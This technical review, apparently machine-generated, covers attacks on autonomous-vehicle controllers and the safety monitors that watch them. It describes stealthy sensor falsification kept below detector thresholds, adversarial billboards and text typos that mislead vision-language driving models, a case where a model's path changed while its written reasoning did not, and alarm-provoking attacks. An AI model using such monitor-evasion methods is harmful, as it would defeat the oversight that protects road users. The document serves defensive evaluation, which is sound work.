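Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR and the older detector by Choi and colleagues against the largest falsification each would miss. When they falsified a drone's altitude for 20 s, the drone crashed with the older detector. With SAVIOR, its altitude shifted slowly, and it returned to the intended height once the falsification ended. Stealthy changes to the gyroscope and satellite readings also pushed the drone further from its target with the older detector than with SAVIOR.

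Quinonez and colleagues compared the largest undetected deviation within 35 s with the average time between false alarms, because a detection rate cannot measure resistance to manipulation that is undetected by definition. This comparison is fairer than deviation alone, since any detector can limit an attacker if it raises alarms constantly. SAVIOR did better on this measure too.

The tests of stealthy attacks used only drones. The comparison of detection rates included the model car, but nobody measured how far an undetected falsification could move it. The result for a road car would depend on how accurately a model predicts its motion on hills, in wind and on wet roads.

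### Comparing one sensor with another

A prediction-based check limits how fast the error grows, but not how large it becomes. Comparing two sensors can limit its size if the attacker has falsified only one of them. With the same settings as before, CUSUM would raise no alarm at a disagreement of 0.55 m for one reading and 0.05 m from then on. After three seconds the undetected error would be 0.05 m instead of 2.0 m, because the genuine sensor's readings do not drift along with the false ones.

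*Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on two small cars driving in a platoon, one following the other at a fixed distance. The follower measured the leader's distance and sideways position with both a camera and a lidar. The Shared Reality monitor used CUSUM to accumulate the differences between the two sensors' measurements, and ran alongside separate SAVIOR detectors for each sensor.

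The researchers replaced the camera image with one in which the line on the track and the leading car moved gradually to one side. The following car began to turn with them. SAVIOR's total stayed below 20% of its alarm level. Shared Reality, which allowed the sensors to differ by up to 10 cm, raised an alarm.

| Shift of the image per frame | Shared Reality | SAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 6.07 s | No alarm |
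| 70 pixels | Alarm, but slower than SAVIOR | 0.04 s |
| 100 pixels | 0.17 s | 0.07 s |

SAVIOR reacts faster to abrupt changes and Shared Reality also catches slow ones, so the two methods complement each other. For a slow falsification, the error that builds up before detection matters more than the six-second delay itself.

A road car would probably need a larger allowance than 10 cm, because the test used a flat floor, a printed tag and a plate on the back of the leading car, which all make measurement easier. Quinonez and colleagues also assume that both sensors are working within their normal limits, so glare could look like an attack. An attacker who slowly falsified all the sensors' readings in the same way would go undetected, and researchers have misled camera, lidar and radar together in earlier tests.

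With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so the test cars stopped. A vehicle with five sensors could keep driving if one became suspect, and head for a safe parking place if three did.

### Altered scenes and learned controllers

An attacker can deceive a learned controller without falsifying any sensor reading. For example, the camera may correctly record a pattern printed on the road or a billboard, but the network responds to it wrongly. Because the measurement is genuine and the car carries out the resulting command, a motion check may find no residual. The calculated limit on falsified readings therefore does not limit the effect of such an input.

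Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed altered advertisements beside simulated roads and tested three driving systems based on vision-language models. The systems recommended accelerating when a pedestrian was crossing ahead, or turning right when a concrete barrier ran along the right side of a motorway, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the alterations, they gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

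The effect usually lasted six to eight consecutive frames, taken half a second apart. A monitor that waits for three to five frames to agree would therefore filter out brief errors but not this one. One of the systems, LeapVAD, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of the altered frames but gave the unsafe advice in 68%, so it must have done both in some frames. A monitor that checks only whether the network detected the pedestrian would miss those cases.

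Combining several sensors does not necessarily protect a controller when an attacker disturbs one of them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the camera images of two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which also use other sensors. The driving score fell by up to 99% on a simulated 1.1 km route. Intermittent disturbances could also cause severe failures, and an alarm that requires several suspicious images in a row might miss such disturbances. Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames. It learns to recognise three kinds of disturbance, but an attacker might use a different kind.

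Newer planners that generate candidate paths are also vulnerable, though the evidence is weaker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four of these planners on recorded drives. In one recording, a printed pattern raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A random pattern left the rates unchanged. All these percentages are multiples of 1/12, so each increase may represent only two additional collisions.

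Attackers can also manipulate a controller through its language input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the images unchanged and added spelling and formatting errors to the text that NVIDIA's Alpamayo models receive. In simulation, this moved the car measurably further from its correct path in up to 72% of runs, and collisions increased. The path sometimes changed a great deal while the model's written reasoning hardly changed, so monitoring the reasoning is not a reliable way to detect the manipulation.

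### What an independent check would stop

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, come closest to testing an independent check against altered scenes. They attacked three complete driving agents from a public simulation contest, including the rules and tracking controllers around their networks. Patterns on the road made all three agents stop unnecessarily.

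False steering was much harder to cause. The altered scenes changed the direction the networks planned, but two agents, TCP and NEAT, kept to their lanes. Both agents use satellite positioning to compare the planned direction with the direction to the next point on the route, and ignore the network if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still made its turn correctly without the rule, probably because of its tracking controller.

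The rule worked because it did not depend on the camera. But it tolerates some deviation, so it would accept a small false one. The simulated attacker knew the networks but not the rules, and one who also knew how much deviation the rule tolerates might achieve more. The tests covered only two places in one simulated town.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an altered scene made a simulated car veer off the road into a fence. A monitor with its own distance measurements could reject the command to steer toward the fence, but a deceived controller can also err in many ways that break no distance rule.

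| Effect on the car | Would a distance check reject it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates towards a pedestrian | Yes, if the monitor's own sensors detect the pedestrian | – |
| Turns into a barrier or fence | Yes, if the check covers sideways distances | A map of the road edge |
| Leaves its lane on an empty road | No | A separate measurement of the lane or route |
| Drifts within its lane | No | A comparison with the lane centre, if the drift exceeds the allowance |
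| Brakes gently for no reason | No | A check that something ahead explains the braking |
| Takes the wrong turning | No | A comparison with the planned route |

A drift within the lane is limited in size. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, and a monitor can intervene before the car crosses the line. But the drift reduces the clearance that the car may need when a lorry comes the other way.

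Distance rules also allow needless braking, which can do more harm. Even if a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², it stops in moving traffic within ten seconds.

A deceived car can also drive well while going to the wrong place. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used changing images on a vehicle ahead to influence SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and a version of TCP. In simulation, each reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. SimLingo braked hard less often than in normal driving on the same routes, and it ran none of the seven red lights. It violated two of five stop signs by stopping only once where the rules required a second stop.

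No distance rule would have prevented these diversions, but separately comparing the car's position with the passenger's route could reveal the first wrong turn. The result for TCP seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' result, in which a route rule overrode false steering. The two tests used different versions of TCP and different kinds of altered scene, so they do not show whether that rule would have stopped the diversion.

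### Provoking the alarm

An attacker may want to cause an alarm rather than avoid one. *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems* (Nasser, Ma and Muralidharan, 2017) examines 18 safety mechanisms in the AUTOSAR software standard. For five of them, the most severe response is to disable the function that uses the faulty data. For the other 13, it is a reset or a shutdown of the operating system. These responses make sense for random faults, but they let anyone who can cause a fault switch off a working function.

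Message authentication prevents some of this because the receiving ECU ignores forged messages. It does not help when genuine messages fail to arrive. When Nasser and colleagues flooded a model car's network with traffic, so few steering and drive commands got through that the car became very difficult to control. They note that a real vehicle with timeout monitoring would disable the affected functions.

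In another test, the weak point was authentication, because an ECU must take time to check each message before it can reject it. Checking one burst took 1.04 ms, just over the task's 1 ms budget, and AUTOSAR lets designers configure a shutdown as the response to such an overrun. Nasser and colleagues chose the budget themselves, so a real ECU might have more time.

A monitor for a learned controller creates the same opportunity if it brakes at every alarm. A low false-alarm rate in ordinary driving gives little protection, because even if the monitor raises only one false alarm by chance in 10,000 hours, an attacker can trigger one when a lorry is close behind.

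Stricter settings also make alarms easier to provoke. With an allowance of 0.05 m and a threshold of 0.5 m, a single false reading must be off by more than 0.55 m to trigger an alarm. Halving the threshold lowers that to 0.3 m. A lower threshold reduces the harm from undetected errors but increases the harm from provoked alarms, unless the response to an alarm is safe even when nothing is wrong.

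### Defences

A more accurate model lets the designer use a smaller allowance without causing more false alarms. For a road car, that means including the slope, the load and the brake delay in the prediction. The designer should also calculate how much error can still go undetected and include it in the safety margin, as with the extra 2 m of distance to a stopped car.

Using more diverse sensors prevents an attacker from gradually increasing a falsification without limit, as long as at least one relevant sensor still gives genuine readings. It also lets the monitor reject dangerous commands from a deceived controller. Detecting the subtler effects requires independent information about the lane, the route and the reason for braking, which distance sensors alone can't provide.

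Filtering the controller's inputs can help, but the benefit varies. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that simple rules for cleaning up the text substantially reduced the effect on Alpamayo. Image smoothing did much less against the diversions that Sun and colleagues tested. On short routes, successful diversions fell from 13 to 9 out of 14, and in four of the five failed diversions the car still followed at least 98% of the false route.

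To be safe when triggered wrongly, a fallback should keep steering and braking available. Nasser and colleagues note that a reset may be the right response to compromised software, but a sudden loss of power steering is unacceptable. They therefore want safety and security engineers to agree on the response, with enough redundancy to keep essential functions running during an attack. They also recommend recording network traffic when a fault occurs, to help investigators distinguish an attack from a breakdown.

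Braking in stages helps here too, if the monitor brakes gently when one sensor detects danger and fully only when a second, independent sensor confirms it. An attacker would then have to deceive both sensors to cause an emergency stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.3 s while it waits for confirmation, and then at 6 m/s², needs about 3 m more to stop than if it had braked fully from the start. The designer can add this distance to the required gap. But an attacker who can hide a real obstacle from the second sensor could prevent full braking, so the monitor must brake harder as the measured gap shrinks, even without confirmation.

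## Testing the monitor together with the controller

Developers can estimate a car's crash rate by testing its two parts separately. They measure how often the controller would crash on its own, and what share of those crashes the monitor prevents, which is its coverage. Then they multiply:

$$\text{crash rate with monitor} = \text{crash rate of controller alone} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

Suppose the controller would crash once in 1,000 hours and the monitor's coverage is 99%. The car should then crash once in 100,000 hours. Confirming that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 hours of driving without a crash. The shortcut of measuring the crash rate and the coverage separately takes far less testing. The unmonitored controller would crash about ten times in 10,000 simulated hours, which is enough for a rough estimate of its crash rate, and the developers can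 measure coverage on simulated emergencies.

The formula holds as long as both figures come from the same controller. But developers retrain learned controllers often, and they may keep the old coverage figure because the monitor has not changed.

### Why coverage changes when the monitor does not

Coverage is an average over the hazards that the controller creates. If it creates $h_i$ hazards of type $i$ in a given time, and the monitor prevents a share $c_i$ of the resulting crashes, then

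$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i h_i\, c_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Retraining the controller changes the $h_i$, so it changes the average even if every $c_i$ stays the same. In the invented example below, the monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stopped vehicles but only 30% of crashes with vehicles coming from the side. The crash figures are per 100,000 hours.

| Controller | Crashes into stopped vehicles, without monitor | Crashes with vehicles from the side, without monitor | Coverage | All crashes with monitor |
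|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 78% | 22 |
| Retrained, version A | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Retrained, version B | 10 | 35 | 43% | 25.5 |

With the old coverage of 78%, the shortcut predicts 6.6 crashes for version A and 9.9 for version B, less than half the true figures. Version B is more worrying because it would crash less than half as often as the original without the monitor, yet it crashes more often than the original when both have the monitor. That can happen only if retraining makes some kind of hazard more frequent, since removing easy hazards lowers the coverage but does not add crashes.

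### Five controllers and one lidar monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They used reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end network as the controller, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning and used a lidar, which the controller did not. It compared two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking when the car was running out of room to stop.

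Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 routes with four traffic conditions and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Every scenario ran twice:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the simulator recorded its commands.
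2. The simulator replayed the same commands with the monitor running. It logged the monitor's alerts but did not let it brake until two seconds before the recorded crash.
3. In those last two seconds the monitor could brake. If the car avoided the collision, the crash counted as prevented.

The delay kept the comparison fair. Without it, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not have tested how the monitor responds to it.

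The table shows the results with twice the default number of vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the last controller crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor on, it crashed 18% more often. The ranking reversed in all four traffic conditions, although the difference was slight in default traffic (0.125 against 0.120 crashes per km).

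Combining the last controller's crash rate with the second controller's coverage gives a predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four conditions. The actual rate with the monitor was 0.174, so the shortcut's estimate was 39% too low. Because the monitored car crashed more often than predicted, the last controller must have created more of the hazards that this monitor handles badly. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so the results do not show which hazards these were.

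The monitor raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1.0% of safe simulation steps. With twice as many vehicles, the rate rose from 0.4% for the first controller to 0.8% for the last, so retraining can affect false alarms as well as coverage. These rates count every alert raised more than two seconds before a crash as false, though some may have been justified early warnings.

Terrosi and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply widely. The controllers were immature, and even the last one crashed about every two to three kilometres when driving without the monitor. The monitor also could not cause a crash in their set-up, because it could brake only when a crash was already imminent. On a road, needless braking can cause crashes, and retraining could make it more frequent if the controller learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that triggered the monitor's braking.

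The study claims to prove that the effect can occur, but leaves open how common it is. That possibility is enough to rule out a safety argument that simply reuses an old coverage figure for a new controller.

### When fewer failures are harder to detect

Coverage can drop without making the whole system less safe. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. An unchanged vision-language model judged from an image whether each attempt succeeded. In one type of failure, a "hover", the arm still held the cube above the tray floor.

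| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

More of the remaining hovers were below the rim of the tray, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. The judge therefore missed a larger share of the hovers, but far fewer in total, because hovers had become rare. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share missed and the total.

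The main result covers one judge, one task and one camera position. Part of the shift came from the method used to update the controller. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, including the failures, hardly changed the success rate but still raised the judge's acceptance of hovers to 41.4%.

### What recorded attacks leave out

Researchers usually test intrusion detectors differently, by recording network traffic, adding attacks and counting how many messages the detector classifies correctly.

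Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, surveyed 53 detectors and ran methods from 17 papers on the same data. Their traffic came from the electronics of a 2014 Toyota Corolla on a test bench, with three ECUs and 23 message types. They injected floods of messages, replayed traffic, false speed values and diagnostic commands. For the masquerade attack, in which false messages replace the genuine ones at the normal rate, they edited a recording because silencing a real ECU for long enough was too difficult.

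The masquerade attack is the closest to a faulty controller, since only the content of the messages is wrong. The recording of this attack contained 456,790 normal messages and 9,331 false ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. One detector based on message frequency caught none of the false messages. Liu and colleagues also found relatively low detection rates for detectors that examine content.

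Tests like these can compare detectors of injected traffic, but they are much less useful for testing a monitor of commands, because a recording does not change in response to what the detector does. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) describes a CARLA simulation in which an attacker falsified the speed reading of a car with adaptive cruise control. A false value of 90 km/h consistently led to a collision, while lower values such as 60 km/h did not. Scoring by message count would make both falsifications appear equally serious.

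Ben Othmane and colleagues want the detector's alarm to trigger emergency braking. Only a closed-loop test, in which the car responds to the controller's commands and the monitor's interventions, can show whether that braking comes in time or causes another crash. Such tests are hard to do on a real road, and *can-train-and-test* (2023) notes that researchers are cautious about attacking a car while someone is driving it.

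The recordings also contain no wrong commands from a legitimate sender. As in CAHOOT's training data, the labels depend on who sent a message, so rejecting a dangerous command from the controller would count as a false alarm. Relabeling the recordings would not solve this, because a test bench has no road in front of it and so no gap to judge the command against.

Recordings can give misleading scores even for the attacks they contain. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) ran five detectors on up to eight sets of traffic each, drawn from seven public collections. They used a score on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A detector that looks for unusual message sequences scored 99.6 on traffic from a Volvo and 11.6 on traffic from another car, recorded on a dynamometer. A detector that learns statistical features of normal traffic scored 10.1 on the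 Volvo traffic and 93.3 on the dynamometer traffic.

Some of the variation may come from how researchers made the recordings. In one widely used collection, they recorded the attacks while the car was stationary and the normal traffic while it was being driven, so a detector could score well by recognising a parked car. In another, they inserted most of the attack messages afterwards and adjusted the timestamps. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020) warns that this can produce unrealistic traffic, because real timing depends on which messages win access to the bus. In closed-loop simulation, a monitor could similarly learn the peculiarities of one simulator, so a good result in CARLA needs confirmation elsewhere.

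### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

Random simulated drives are an inefficient way to find a monitor's weak points, because the monitor already handles many of them correctly. In *EvoEye* (2026), Cheng, Briand and Xie use the monitor's own errors to guide the search. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Baidu Apollo. It estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The search works as follows:

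1. Run random scenarios for six hours and train a first version of the monitor on them.
2. Pick an earlier scenario and change some of its settings, such as another car's speed or the moment it cuts in. If the monitor made large or very uneven errors in similar scenarios, keep the change small. Otherwise, try something quite different.
3. Run the new scenario and compare the predicted risk with what happened.
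4. After every 20 new scenarios, retrain the monitor and recalculate its errors on all the earlier ones.

The search lasts another six hours. It differs from an ordinary search for crashes, which can keep producing crashes that the monitor already predicts. Cheng and colleagues tested it in two scenarios, cars cutting in on a motorway and an unprotected junction, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe frames. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that the monitor flagged.

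| Additional training data | Motorway, all dangerous frames | Junction, all dangerous frames | Motorway, frames missed at first | Junction, frames missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random scenarios | 42.6% | 69.5% | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Search for crashes | 39.9% | 65.8% | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 47.9% |

Data from the error-guided search gave the best results in every column. On the motorway, the other two kinds of extra data made the monitor worse overall. The monitor still missed more than half of the frames it had missed at first.

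A more sensitive threshold may account for a small part of the gain at the junction, since the published precision and recall imply that false alarms rose from about 4.8% to 6.2% of safe frames. But the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, also rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, so the monitor got better at telling dangerous frames from safe ones.

The results for whole drives show that a detection rate can easily make a monitor look better than it is. Before the search, the monitor raised an alarm in all 25 motorway drives that ended in a crash, but its precision implies that it also raised one in 42 of the 50 drives that did not. In half of the crashes, the first alarm came at least 4.2 s before impact, outside the three-second window that the monitor was trained to recognise, so some of these alarms may have preceded a crash by chance. A comparison monitor based on the RSS distance rules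 was credited with detecting 3 of the 25 crashes, although every frame it flagged was safe.

Cheng and colleagues did not connect the monitor to the brakes, so they measured its warnings, not whether it could prevent crashes. Their monitor also depends on Apollo's own representation of the vehicle's surroundings. But a reviewer could use the same search to test a monitor that has separate sensors and can apply the brakes, looking for drives that end in a crash despite the monitor.

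### A test procedure

A reviewer could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fix the versions.** Record the exact versions of the controller, monitor, thresholds and fallback, and test them as one system. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover whenever one of the components changes.

2. **Collect the controller's own crashes.** Run it without the monitor, sort the crashes by type, and replay each one with the monitor active, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Report coverage separately for each type. Then search for further crashes that the monitor fails to prevent.

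3. **Inject faults by type.** Include forged commands, weak brakes, objects missing from the controller's perception, manipulated images and faults in the monitor's own sensors. Some faults should affect both components at once, such as a wrong clock or heavy rain, because shared failures can outweigh all the others. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) keeps such tests repeatable by using a parked obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. If the monitor handles 59 independent cases of one fault without a miss, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Getting below 1% takes 299 cases.

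4. **Let the monitor act for the whole drive.** Put other vehicles behind the car, let them react, and count every crash, including those that the monitor causes. A monitored drive diverges from the unmonitored one after the first intervention, so compare crash rates over many drives instead of matching individual crashes.

5. **Give the attackers the settings.** Testers who know the model, the allowance and the threshold should try to cause a crash without an alarm, and also to trigger hard braking when a lorry is close behind. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, show why ordinary test data are not enough. Five detectors did well on such data, but all of them missed many more attacks after small changes to the content of the messages. The two researchers did not establish whether the altered messages would still have affected the car, which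 a closed-loop run can settle.

6. **Count false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.** Test scenarios contain far too many hazards for this. Count separate alarms as well as flagged frames, and note how hard the car would have braked each time. Supporting a rate below one false alarm in 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 hours without any. A fleet can collect these hours with the monitor running but disconnected from the brakes.

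7. **Repeat the tests after every retraining.** Old scenarios mainly reveal the old controller's mistakes, so search for new ones too. Changes to the vehicle also call for a repeat. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), collisions occurred when the braking force was low or the mass was high and the safety shield, which overrides unsafe actions, kept its old settings. Updating the shield eliminated them, but with weak brakes it then intervened more often. A developer may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold in such a case, and *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that doing so merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. Compare the crash rates of the old and new versions with the monitor on, and reject the update if the rate has risen, even if the new controller drives better alone.
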